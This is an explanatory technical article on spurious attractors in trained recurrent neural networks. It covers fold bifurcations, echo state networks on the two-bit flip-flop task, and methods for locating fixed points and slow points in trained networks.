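# Spurious attractors in trained recurrent networks and the output errors they cause

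## Stable states in recurrent networks and when one is spurious

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose next internal state depends on both its current state and its current input. This dependence on its current state gives it a memory, which makes it useful for sequential data such as speech, handwriting or time series. When the network has to remember one of a few discrete possibilities, such as whether a switch is on or off, it usually stores each one as a stable state of its dynamics, where it stays until an input pushes it out. Training can also produce stable states that the task does not need, called spurious attractors. An ordinary input may push the network into one of these, and the output is then wrong or inaccurate until a later input pushes the network out.

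The central study, *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019), traced the errors of one trained network to two spurious attractors. It covered a few networks and a single benchmark task, so the result is a well-documented case but weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### The network and its fixed points

Two equations describe the network:

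x[k] = tanh(M x[k−1] + W_in u[k])

z[k] = W_o x[k]

Here k counts time steps, u[k] is the input at step k, and z[k] is the output. The internal state x[k] is a list of numbers, one per neuron. The set of all possible lists is the state space, which has 500 dimensions for a network of 500 neurons. The matrix M holds the weights between neurons, W_in the weights from the input to the neurons, and W_o the weights from the neurons to the output. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and it is applied to each neuron separately. The read-out is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of neuron values. Ceni and colleagues write a slightly more general update, with a small noise term and a leak rate that can slow the neurons down, but they ran their simulations without leakage.

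When the input is held at zero, the state follows x[k] = tanh(M x[k−1]), and a fixed point is a state that this rule maps to itself. For example, a single neuron with weight 3 has three fixed points, because x = tanh(3x) has the solutions 0 and roughly 0.995 and −0.995. If the neuron starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.29, 0.70, 0.97 and 0.99, approaching 0.995. If it starts at −0.1, it approaches −0.995. These two points are attractors, meaning that all nearby states converge to them. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to it, which is the positive numbers for 0.995 and the negative numbers for −0.995. Zero is not an attractor, because small deviations from it grow.

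A fixed point is stable if the slope of the curve there is smaller than 1 in magnitude, because each step multiplies a small deviation by that slope. Here the slope at a fixed point is 3(1 − x²), which is 3 at zero and about 0.03 at the outer points, so only the outer points are stable. (With many neurons, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, and a fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in magnitude.) A weight below 1 would leave zero as the only fixed point. At weight 0.5, a neuron that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.38, 0.19 and then 0.09, and its starting value is soon lost.

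With weight 3 the neuron is a one-bit memory, and an input can rewrite it. If the input weight is 6, a pulse of −1 takes a neuron resting at 0.995 to tanh(2.985 − 6), or about −0.995, where it stays. With an input weight of 2, the same pulse would only lower it to 0.755, and the neuron would return to its positive resting value. The excitability threshold is the size of the smallest push that moves the state into another basin. It becomes important when there are many attractors and the state can be pushed in many directions.

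A saddle is a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, so it needs at least two dimensions. Two such neurons with no connection between them have nine fixed points: four attractors near the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), a point at the origin that repels in every direction, and four saddles. At the saddle (0, 0.995), the first neuron is at its unstable fixed point and the second is at a stable one. This saddle lies on the border between the basins of (1, 1) and (−1, 1). In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak saw the same arrangement in a trained network of 1,000 neurons. As they increased the strength of an input pulse in small steps, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the next attractor.

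### The two-bit flip-flop

The central study uses an old memory task as its benchmark. A network has two input channels and two outputs, and each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. Pulses are +1 or −1 and last one time step. In the simulations of Ceni and colleagues, a pulse arrived with probability 0.1 at each step, on one of the two channels and with either sign equally likely. Without a pulse, the input is (0, 0). Each output should be +1 or −1, so the pair has four permitted values. With five possible inputs, there are 20 cases, and the network must get all of them right.

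| Current output | Input (0, 0) | Input (1, 0) | Input (−1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | no change | no change | (−1, 1) | no change | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | no change | no change | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | no change |
| (−1, 1) | no change | (1, 1) | no change | no change | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | no change | (1, −1) | no change | (−1, 1) | no change |

The pair of neurons described above solves this task if each neuron receives one channel with an input weight of 6 and the output is the state. Ceni and colleagues designed a network of this form by hand, with an adjustable coupling between the neurons. With the coupling at zero, each neuron computes tanh(3 × its old value + 6 × its input), so the network can be worked through on paper. Suppose it starts at (−0.995, −0.995).

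| Step | Input | New state | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.995, −0.995) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0.995, −0.995) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.995, 0.995) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1.000, 0.995) | (1, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 0) | (0.995, 0.995) | (1, 1) |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | (−0.995, 0.995) | (−1, 1) |

At step 4 the pulse repeats what the first neuron already holds. It pushes the neuron slightly further into the flat end of the tanh curve, and one step later the state is back at the attractor.

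Steps 2 and 5 have the same input but require different outputs. The output depends only on the input and the internal state, so the internal state must differ between the two steps. If two histories that required different outputs led to the same internal state, the network would produce the same output after both, for as long as the inputs matched. Each of the four output values therefore needs its own set of internal states, and these sets can't overlap. The network must also be able to stay within each set indefinitely, because the task puts no upper limit on the gap between two pulses. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved more generally that a recurrent network that carries out a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mirror the states of the smallest machine that can do the same computation. For k bits, that machine has 2^k states.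 Sussillo and Barak trained a network on three bits, and it had the expected eight attractors, one for each memory.

A lasting state does not strictly have to be a stable fixed point. A small repeating cycle could serve the same purpose, and so could a state that drifts very slowly, if the gaps are of limited length. In *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and concluded that such networks can learn dynamics that do not correspond to hyperbolic attractors, the standard kind whose stability can be determined from the slopes. Four stable fixed points are the usual solution to the two-bit task, but a given network may not have them, so one should check before relying on them.

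### Echo state networks

Ceni and colleagues trained echo state networks, the simplest kind of recurrent network to train. As Jaeger explains in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, a large recurrent network, the reservoir, has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights W_o. Finding W_o is a linear problem with a single solution. After running the network and recording its states, one chooses the W_o that minimizes the mean-squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between output and target.

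In this plain form the network is unsuited to the flip-flop. An echo state network usually has the echo state property, meaning that a given input sequence leads it to the same path from any starting state. During a long stretch of zero input, it would therefore lose every trace of the last pulse. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) gives running addition modulo N as a similar task, in which the same sequence of numbers must lead to N different answers depending on the starting value. Such tasks need a network with several coexisting stable responses to the same input.

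The remedy in the flip-flop study is to feed the output back into the reservoir through a further set of fixed random weights, W_fb:

x[k] = tanh(W_r x[k−1] + W_in u[k] + W_fb z[k−1])

W_r stands for the random reservoir weights. Because z = W_o x, the feedback term is just another set of connections between the neurons, and the equation reduces to the one at the beginning with M = W_r + W_fb W_o. Training therefore changes the internal dynamics without changing W_r, because each new W_o gives a new M and a new set of fixed points. The trained networks in the study had 500 neurons and a training sequence of 50,000 steps. The feedback line carried the correct output during training and the network's own output afterwards.

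### When an attractor is spurious

This procedure does not limit the network to four attractors. Training rewards outputs that match the target along the training sequence, regardless of how many stable states the network forms. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (discrete-time recurrent neural network) gives a formal account of when a recurrent network behaves as a finite-state machine. It assigns each state of the machine a separate region of the network's state space, and some regions may belong to no state. If an attractor lies in one of these unassigned regions, the network can settle into a state that has no meaning in the task. Extra attractors typically arise through fold bifurcations, in which a change in the weights makes a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together.

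A spurious attractor is an attractor of the trained network that corresponds to no state the task requires. An attractor that represents a required state and gives the right output is a task attractor. Whether an attractor is spurious therefore depends on the task as well as the network's equations. For example, the outputs of the two-neuron network could control two valves, with 1 for open and −1 for closed, under the rule that at least one valve must stay open. A pulse that would close the last open valve should then have no effect, so this task has three states. The attractor near (−1, −1), which the flip-flop task requires, is now spurious, and an ordinary pulse can lead the network into it. From (1, −1), the input (−1, 0) closes the one open valve, and both valves stay closed until the next positive pulse.

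The definition leaves two borderline cases. In the first, a network has two attractors that give the same correct output and respond alike to every later pulse. They are copies of one required state, and there is no reason to count either as spurious. The second case depends on how much accuracy the task demands. An attractor with output (−0.7, −0.6) has the same signs as (−1, −1), which is good enough for a user who reads only the signs. If the user needs the values, the attractor causes errors, and it is also superfluous when the network has a proper attractor for (−1, −1).

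The word "spurious" has an older use in work on Hopfield networks, which are associative memories. A Hopfield network consists of units with the values 1 and −1. A formula computes its weights from the patterns to be stored, and the network then starts from a damaged pattern and settles into a stable one. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) lists the stable states that arise without having been stored: the inverse of every stored pattern, mixtures of an odd number of patterns and, when there are many patterns, "spin-glass" states that resemble none of them. The simplest mixture of three patterns is a majority vote, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the three. For random patterns, this mixture agrees with each original in about three quarters of the units. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) explains why mixtures of an even number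 of patterns are different: with two patterns, the vote is a tie for half of the units, and in the standard model such mixtures are saddles rather than stable states. By the textbook's formula, five stored patterns already allow 80 mixtures of three, counting inverted patterns as separate ingredients.

Mixture states in a Hopfield network follow from the storage rule, so one can write many of them down before running the network. In a trained network, one has to search for the attractors after training. A Hopfield network also settles undisturbed from a starting pattern, while a flip-flop network receives pulses for as long as it runs, and each pulse can move it into or out of a spurious attractor. In both kinds of network, whether an attractor is spurious depends on the network's purpose. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*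 (2025) defines spurious states as stable attractors that the network did not learn, but it also describes useful ones. A "prototype state" was never among the stored patterns but can represent a group of similar ones. *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025), which is closer to the case of trained recurrent networks, uses the term "untrained attractors" for attractors that a reservoir network produces although it was trained to reproduce others.

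"Spurious valleys" are different from spurious attractors. Horn, De Jesús and Hagan (2009), in *Spurious Valleys in the Error Surface of Recurrent Networks*, studied the training error as a function of the weights and found narrow valleys unrelated to the right solution. Their simplest example is one linear neuron. For a fixed input sequence, its output is a polynomial in the feedback weight, with the inputs as coefficients. If the polynomial has a root larger than 1 in magnitude, an unstable network, whose output should grow without bound, gives almost no output for that sequence, and the error drops. The valley's location depends on the sequence. Each point on the error surface is a different network, so a valley can misdirect training, whereas a spurious attractor is a state of one trained network with fixed weights and does its harm when the network runs.

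That harm is easy to overlook. Ceni and colleagues describe a flip-flop network with an MSE of about 10⁻³, which most people would accept without checking further, yet its output occasionally settled visibly away from the target. The same average error can come from small inaccuracies everywhere or from a few episodes of the same mistake, and these need different repairs. The practical problem is to find out why a network with a low average error sometimes gives the same kind of wrong output.

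## How training creates extra stable states

Training changes a network's weights, and a small change in a single weight can add a stable state or remove one. The one-neuron memory from the previous section shows how this happens once it has a constant term w:

x[k] = tanh(m x[k−1] + w)

The number m is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself. In a larger network, w is the weighted sum of the other neurons' values plus the input. Training therefore changes both m and w.

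### The fold bifurcation in one neuron

A fixed point satisfies x = tanh(m x + w). Applying the inverse function, artanh, to both sides and rearranging gives

w = artanh(x) − m x

The neuron has one fixed point for every x at which the right-hand side equals the given w. The slope of the right-hand side is 1/(1 − x²) − m. If m is 1 or less, this slope is never negative, so the curve climbs steadily and reaches each value of w exactly once. The neuron then has a single fixed point, whatever w is. If m is greater than 1, the curve climbs, falls and climbs again. It turns at x = −s and x = s, where its slope is zero:

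s = √((m − 1)/m)

The height of the curve is m·s − artanh(s) at x = −s, and the negative of that at x = s. For any w between these two heights there are three fixed points, and for any w outside them there is one. The fold bifurcation is the border between the two cases:

w = ±(m·s − artanh(s))

Ceni and colleagues derive the same curve and use m = 2.5 as their example. For that value, s = √0.6 ≈ 0.775, and the fold lies at w = 1.936 − 1.032 ≈ 0.90. Solving the fixed-point equation for a few values of w shows how the fixed points change near the fold.

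| w | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.986 | 0 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | −0.955 | −0.343 | 0.995 |
| 0.88 | −0.839 | −0.695 | 0.998 |
| 0.95 | none | none | 0.998 |

As w rises, the lower stable state and the unstable state approach each other, meet at −0.775 and disappear. At that point the slope of the update, m(1 − x²), is 1, which is the limit of stability. If w falls instead, a stable state appears where there was none, with an unstable state beside it. The upper stable state hardly moves in either case. A network can therefore gain an attractor while its existing attractors keep working as before.

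Just beyond the fold, the neuron still slows down near the point where the two states vanished. At w = 0.95, a neuron that starts at −0.9 takes 14 steps to become positive, and it spends most of them moving slowly past −0.775. The delay grows as w approaches the fold. This slow region is called a ghost, and some networks learn to use one as a timer.

When w is exactly zero, the neuron is symmetric and new states appear through a pitchfork bifurcation instead. As m rises through 1, the fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable states emerge on either side of it. For m below −1, the neuron can alternate between two values. Ceni and colleagues note that this alternation is harmful in the flip-flop task, which needs steady outputs.

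### Two extra attractors from one weight

With a second neuron, a fold can turn a correct memory into a faulty one. Suppose that a network has to remember one bit and that its output is the average of two neurons, x and y:

x[k] = tanh(3x[k−1] + γ y[k−1])

y[k] = tanh(3y[k−1])

The second neuron receives no input from the first and settles at 0.995 or −0.995. The first neuron then receives a constant term w = 0.995γ or its negative. For m = 3, the fold occurs at w = 1.303, or γ = 1.31.

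With γ = 1.4, the constant term is beyond the fold, so the first neuron must take the sign of the second. The network has two attractors, with outputs close to 1 and −1, as the task requires. With γ = 1.2, the first neuron can also hold the opposite sign. Two more attractors appear at about (−0.913, 0.995) and (0.913, −0.995), with outputs of 0.04 and −0.04. Neither output stands for a value of the bit, so both attractors are spurious.

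Predicting the attractors from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix is a common shortcut, but it can fail because those eigenvalues only determine whether the state at the origin is stable. In this network, which is a case of a counterexample from Ceni and colleagues, both eigenvalues are 3 for every γ, yet there are two attractors in one case and four in the other. Folds can happen far from the origin without changing these eigenvalues.

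### What output feedback adds to a reservoir

In the echo state networks of the central study, training changes the effective matrix M = W_r + W_fb W_o only through the output weights W_o. With 500 neurons and two outputs, M has 250,000 entries, but training adjusts them through only 1,000 output weights. W_fb W_o has a rank of at most two, so the feedback can push the neurons' summed inputs along only two directions in the 500-dimensional state space.

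Ceni and colleagues scaled the random matrix W_r to a spectral radius (the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue) of 0.9, so without feedback the origin is stable and small disturbances around it die out. They argue that the added matrix causes bifurcations that typically make the origin unstable and create attractors elsewhere, which the network can use for the task. The same process can also produce attractors that the network does not use for the task.

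In *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rivkind and Barak (2015) study this by cutting the feedback loop. They hold the feedback at a fixed value z and let the reservoir settle. Training can succeed only if the reservoir settles to the same state from any starting point. Let G(z) be the output in that state. When the loop is closed again, the network has a fixed point with output z exactly when G(z) = z. Fixed points can therefore be found by searching the space of possible outputs, which has only two dimensions for the flip-flop network, instead of a 500-dimensional space.

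Training brings G(z) close to z at the outputs that the task requires. Elsewhere, G can take any values as long as the regression still fits the recorded data, and any other z where G(z) = z is an additional fixed point. This can happen even when the feedback has low rank. With a single output, G can be a sum of hundreds of S-shaped curves of different widths and signs, which can cross the line G(z) = z many times.

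Two neurons are enough for an example. Suppose that they have no connections to each other, and that their feedback weights are 1 and 5. With the feedback held at z, they settle at tanh(z) and tanh(5z), so the output is

G(z) = a tanh(z) + b tanh(5z)

where a and b are the output weights. The network must have stable outputs at 1 and −1. This requires G(1) = 1, and G(−1) = −1 follows by symmetry. There is one equation for two unknown weights, so many pairs of weights fit the targets perfectly. Here are two of them:

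| a | b | a² + b² | Stable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.482 | 0.633 | 0.63 | −1 and 1 |
| 1.603 | −0.221 | 2.62 | −1, 0 and 1 |

With the weights in the bottom row, the slope of G at zero is 1.603 − 5 × 0.221, or about 0.5, so an output of zero is stable. Any output between about −0.41 and 0.41 shrinks to zero. This can't be detected by comparing the networks' outputs with the training targets, because both networks reproduce the targets without error.

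### Why the regression leaves room for other attractors

A real training run has many more equations than this example. Ceni and colleagues fitted each set of 500 output weights to 50,000 recorded steps by ridge regression. This method minimises the sum of the squared output errors plus λ² times the sum of the squared output weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first sum includes only errors at recorded states, so errors at other states, however large, do not affect the fit.

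The recording also has little variety for its length. In an accurately trained network, Ceni and colleagues found that the fixed points lay in a two-dimensional plane and that the state spent most of its time near it. Pulses pushed the state out of the plane, but the switches from each attractor took place in a three-dimensional subspace. If the training recording is similar, most of its 50,000 equations nearly repeat one another. The ridge penalty is then almost the only limit on the output weights in directions that the recording hardly covers.

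During training, the feedback lines carry the correct output, so every recorded state follows a feedback value of exactly 1 or −1 on each line. If the trained network ever outputs (−0.8, −0.4), it feeds back values that the recording doesn't cover, and nothing in the regression ensures that it returns to (−1, −1). The form of the regression therefore leaves room for spurious attractors, but it isn't enough to predict whether a given network has any.

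The strength of the penalty should matter, because spurious attractors can depend on large output weights that cancel each other at the recorded states but not elsewhere. In the two-neuron example, the weights that produce the spurious attractor have a sum of squares about four times as large as the others. Ceni and colleagues remark in their conclusions that setting λ too low gives networks with many attractors. They did not show the data or specify how low is too low, how many attractors appeared or how many networks they tried, but their remark suggests regularisation as a remedy.

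Symmetry is another source of extra attractors, and its effect can be predicted without simulation. Because tanh is odd, tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). In a network without constant bias terms and with zero input, if x is a fixed point, then −x is also a fixed point and is equally stable. The flip-flop task's attractors fit this rule, since the task requires (−1, −1) as well as (1, 1). Any spurious attractor away from the origin must also have a mirror image. The faulty network in the central study had two spurious attractors, which is consistent with one such pair.

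If a network's equation is symmetric under a change of sign but its target outputs are not, training it to hold those outputs always creates unwanted attractors as well. Rivkind and Barak, for example, trained a tanh network with no bias and no input to hold the outputs 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Because the network's equation is symmetric, every stable state with a positive output has a counterpart with the matching negative output, which is not a target. Their analysis does not cover these counterparts. A constant bias would break the symmetry but would not rule out other kinds of extra attractors.

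### When the required states are stable

Rivkind and Barak asked whether the trained outputs are stable at all. For very large random networks trained to hold a few output levels, their theory predicts how the output behaves after a small disturbance near each target. They compared the theory with simulations of 3,000 neurons. If there are M targets, closing the loop changes only M of the network's eigenvalues, so a linear differential equation of order M describes the output near each target.

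For a single target, the output is stable exactly when the slope of G at the target is less than 1. This always holds for tanh neurons but never for neurons that output zero below a positive threshold and rise linearly above it, so this training method fails for the latter. With several targets, a slope below 1 is necessary but not sufficient. In the network with targets 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the output near 0.5 could oscillate with growing amplitude. With slightly weaker random connections, the network had stable states only at 0.5 and 1.5, not at the required 1.0.

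These failures are the opposite of a spurious attractor, because a required state is unstable or absent. The theory covers only the dynamics close to the targets, so a network can pass this test at every target and still have other attractors further away. A proof that a trained network has no spurious attractors would have to cover the whole state space.

The work on "untrained attractors" mentioned in the previous section shows that reservoir networks produce such attractors in other tasks. It remains unclear how often they appear in networks trained to hold discrete states, and the central study does not give a rate.

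### How attractors appear during gradual learning

Ridge regression finds the output weights in a single step, so there is no gradual learning process to observe. Ceni and colleagues analysed finished networks, and the claim that folds created the spurious attractors rests on bifurcation theory. Most recurrent networks instead learn by gradient descent, which changes the recurrent weights in many small steps, so researchers can follow the attractors as they appear.

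Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, did this for tanh networks that learned two or more memory tasks at once, each with its own input and output. In one setting, two tasks ran in parallel and each required the network to hold one of two values, which makes a two-bit memory much like the flip-flop. They restricted the recurrent weights to a rank-two matrix so that they could draw the whole state space in two dimensions.

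At the start, only the origin was stable. It then became unstable, and a pair of stable states appeared on opposite sides of it. Later the origin became unstable in a second direction, and another pair of stable states appeared shortly afterwards. The network now had the four basins the task required. Each time a direction became unstable, the error on one of the tasks dropped.

Turner and Barak also trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks, with only one task active at a time. When the inactive output did not count towards the error, the networks generally used the same attractors for both tasks. When the inactive output had to be zero, they formed separate attractors. Turner and Barak conclude that, unless something prevents it, networks form the fewest attractors and similar structures that solve the task. They explain that once the first attractor exists, the inputs of both tasks lead the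 state to it, and if the error can fall there, nothing drives learning to produce another.

This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that spurious attractors are a normal result of training, but it has three limits. First, their networks learned by gradient descent on recurrent weights, while those of the central study learned in one regression, so the bias towards few attractors may not carry over. Second, for sets of two to six tasks, they counted the unstable directions at the origin, and the example with γ above shows that this number can stay the same while a fold adds attractors elsewhere. Third, they could view the full landscape only in the networks of rank two.

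Although learning is biased towards few attractors, further training can leave attractors in place after they are no longer needed. Turner and Barak took networks with separate attractors for the two tasks and trained them further under the condition in which shared attractors would have been enough. The networks kept their separate attractors, even with added noise. These surplus attractors still gave the right output.

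### Jumps in the loss

If a bifurcation changes how a network behaves on its training data, the error should change abruptly too. Doya pointed this out for a single neuron in 1992, and Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved a version for networks with piecewise linear neurons. Each neuron in these networks passes on its value if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function), so the state space is divided into regions within which the update is linear.

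According to one theorem, the gradient of the loss grows without limit at a bifurcation where a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. According to a second, the gradient goes to zero when a fixed point or cycle meets the border between two regions, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. At the border, the fixed point or cycle can change its behaviour or collide with another and vanish. When two fixed points vanish this way, the bifurcation is the piecewise linear analogue of a fold.

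Eisenmann and colleagues also tested the link on recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. Their network had 6 state variables, 20 hidden units and 272 trainable parameters. Its error fell during training but jumped several times, and the bifurcations they located coincided with jumps. Shortly before one bifurcation, the network reproduced the neuron's spikes quite well. Afterwards, its state diverged towards minus infinity and it lost what it had learned.

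Eisenmann and colleagues showed that several attractors can exist for the same weights. In a network with two state variables, a cycle of length two and a cycle of length three were both stable, each with its own basin. An extra attractor therefore need not be a fixed point. They did not classify attractors as wanted or unwanted, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often spurious ones form.

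Their theorems help explain why a spurious attractor can form unnoticed. Both apply to training runs that start inside the basin of the attractor that undergoes the bifurcation. If a fold creates an attractor in a part of the state space that no training sequence enters, the outputs on the training data and the loss stay the same. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that no new attractors have formed, though a jump in the loss is a reason to look for them.

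### Abrupt learning with and without new attractors

An abrupt improvement does not always mean that an attractor has formed. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied a task in which the output must stay at 0 for a time T and then switch to 1 for an equally long time. They begin with a system that has one state variable κ and one trainable parameter r:

dκ/dt = κ² + r

For negative r there are two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. They meet in a fold bifurcation at r = 0, and for positive r there are none. If κ starts at zero and r is small and positive, κ stays near zero for a while, then rises sharply after a time π/(2√r). The output switches when κ crosses a high threshold. For the output to switch at time T, training has to bring r to π²/(4T²), which is close to the fold but on the side without fixed points.

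If r falls below a quarter of this value, the switch comes only after the trial has ended. The output is then 0 throughout the trial, and a slight change in r doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. A learning rate that is too high can push r below this threshold. The critical rate shrinks with the fifth power of T and is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. Simulations of the simple system confirmed that learning failed above the critical rate.

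Dinc and colleagues then trained networks of 100 neurons with a rank-one recurrent matrix, so that each network's behaviour can be plotted as a curve in a single variable. At a suitable learning rate, the network learned the delay by forming a ghost, and it had exactly one fixed point after every epoch. At a higher rate, a fold occurred during training, leaving the network with a practically zero gradient from which it could not recover.

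In the stuck network, a new stable state keeps the output at 0, although the task requires it to switch to 1. Dinc and colleagues treat this as a failure of training, but the state also fits the definition of a spurious attractor and is the clearest example of one forming in these studies of gradient descent. It is easier to notice than the flip-flop case because the network fails on every trial and the loss stays high, whereas the faulty flip-flop network had a low average error.

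New attractors were useful in the same group's work on harder tasks. A rank-two network had to remember a cue and respond to it after a delay. It first acquired two stable states, one for each response, and responded too early. Later it formed two ghosts that delayed the response until the right time. Networks with unrestricted recurrent weights also used both fixed points and ghosts.

Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained 100 rank-one networks of 40 neurons each to remember two numbers, shown at marked times, and give their sum at the end. Of these, 97 learned the task. Accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, and the average number of fixed points jumped at the same moment.

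About a fifth of the 97 networks had a single fixed point both while the useful structure formed and afterwards, so they learned without any bifurcation. At least half had only one at the end of training, so in many networks additional fixed points must have existed for a while and then disappeared. The successful networks all had a flat stretch along which the state moved so slowly that it could hold any value between 0 and 2 for the length of a trial.

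The task calls for a continuous range of values, so it needs no separate stable states. Haputhanthri and colleagues counted the additional fixed points but did not test whether any of them caused errors. Their result still matters for finding spurious attractors, because a region where the network's state changes slowly looks like a true fixed point over a short trial, and a state that has hardly moved in 40 steps may move away after 400.

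### Which architectures can have several stable states

All the examples so far depend on a bend in the update function. If the update is linear in the state, there is no bend and no fold:

x[k] = A x[k−1] + B u[k]

With a constant input u, a fixed point must satisfy (I − A)x = Bu, where I is the identity matrix. If I − A is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution. Otherwise, it has either no solution or a continuous set of them, such as a line. The network therefore cannot have two separate stable points.

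ReLU networks avoid this limit because they have many linear regions. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, a region whose matrix is invertible has at most one candidate fixed point, and the candidate is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in that region. A network with M neurons has up to 2^M regions, so several regions can each contain a fixed point. Because the network is linear within each region, its fixed points can be located exactly.

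A network needs a nonlinear update to have more than one stable point, but nonlinearity alone is not enough. If the largest singular value of M is below 1, each step of a tanh network brings any two states closer together, so they converge to the same point. A reservoir with the echo state property behaves similarly. Output feedback can change this only if the loop contains a nonlinearity, because a linear network with a linear output remains linear when the loop is closed.

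State-space layers, the recurrent part of several modern sequence models, normally have a linear update, with nonlinear functions applied only between layers. If each layer is stable by itself and the input to the model is constant, the state of the bottom layer settles at its only fixed point, which gives the next layer a constant input, and so on up the stack. The stack therefore has only one resting state and cannot have a spurious attractor alongside a correct one.

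Some of these layers let the input change the matrix A. This does not alter the conclusion for a constant input, because A is then constant too, but it does allow the layer to solve the flip-flop task. One channel needs only a single state variable:

x[k] = (1 − |u[k]|) x[k−1] + u[k]

A pulse of 1 or −1 erases the old value and writes the new one. Without a pulse, every value of x is a fixed point, so the memory works without attractors. If noise moves x from 1 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9 until the next pulse, while the tanh neuron from the previous section would return to 0.995. If the factor in front of x[k−1] is 0.999 instead of 1, x falls to 37% of its stored value after 1,000 steps. The typical errors of such a layer are therefore drift and fading rather than a jump to a wrong stable value.

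This changes if the model receives its own output as its next input, as a forecasting model does when it predicts many steps ahead. The nonlinear functions between the layers are then part of the loop, as tanh is in the echo state network, and several stable states can coexist. A search for spurious attractors in such a model has to feed its output back as input.

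## Finding the stable states of a trained network

Researchers have to search for a trained network's attractors. The usual method, which goes back to Sussillo and Barak, is to hold the input constant, look for states at which the network's activity stops changing, keep the stable ones, and compare their outputs with those the task requires. A review, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), traces a line of work on trained recurrent networks to this method, and several other studies from 2026 use it with small changes.

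### Holding the input constant

A fixed point is specific to one input value. In the flip-flop task the input is zero between pulses, so the search uses zero. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. They repeated the search at each of the 51 input values and found a fixed point every time. These points did not exist without the input, so a search at zero input would have missed them.

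The update function must include every loop that is active when the network runs. For the echo state networks in the central study, this means using the trained matrix M rather than the reservoir matrix W_r.

The search for stable states normally leaves out noise, but strong noise can noticeably shift the points around which the state fluctuates. This happens because tanh is curved, so its average over a noisy input differs from its value at the average input. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) uses a separate objective function to find the shifted points. In the flip-flop study, where the training noise was 10⁻⁴, the shift is only about 10⁻⁸.

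### Minimising the speed

Let F(x) be the state that follows x under the chosen input. The step from x to F(x) has length zero only at a fixed point, so Sussillo and Barak search for minima of the squared speed:

q(x) = ½‖F(x) − x‖²

Running the network finds attractors but not saddles, because the state moves away from a saddle. Minimising q finds both, because the speed is zero at both. However, the minimisation does not follow the path the network would take, so its result does not show which basin the starting state belongs to. For example, the neuron x[k] = tanh(3x[k−1]) moves from 0.3 to the attractor at 0.995, but going downhill on q from 0.3 leads to the unstable fixed point at 0.

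The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(x) − x), where J is the Jacobian of F at x. Ceni and colleagues used this formula with BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature as it descends, and this made the search several orders of magnitude faster.

Since q usually has many minima, the search has to start from many states. Sussillo and Barak ran their three-bit flip-flop network through all possible transitions between memories and picked 600 of the states it passed through. Searches from these states found 26 fixed points. Eight were the memories, two had four unstable directions each, and the rest were saddles with one unstable direction. Ceni and colleagues drew their starting states at random from a task trajectory, using 100 for a two-neuron network, 200 for a four-neuron network and 500 for a trained network of 500 neurons.

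### Slow points

A minimisation can also stop where q is small but not zero. For a single neuron, the slope of q is (F′(x) − 1)(F(x) − x), which is zero at a fixed point and also wherever F has a slope of 1. The neuron with m = 2.5 in the previous section loses its lower stable state at w ≈ 0.905. At w = 0.95, q still has a local minimum at x = −0.793, where the neuron moves by 0.018 per step and q is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. This minimum is the ghost of the vanished fixed point. Sussillo and Barak use the broader term "slow point" for any state where the network moves very slowly.

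A search rejects such a minimum only if q there exceeds the tolerance, the largest value that still counts as zero. Ceni and colleagues set the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, which is strict enough here. At w = 0.906, however, the minimum of q is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a search with the same tolerance would report a fixed point that doesn't exist. The neuron needs roughly 100 steps to get past this minimum. In the flip-flop task a pulse arrives every ten steps on average, so this slow point would hold the state between pulses much as an attractor does.

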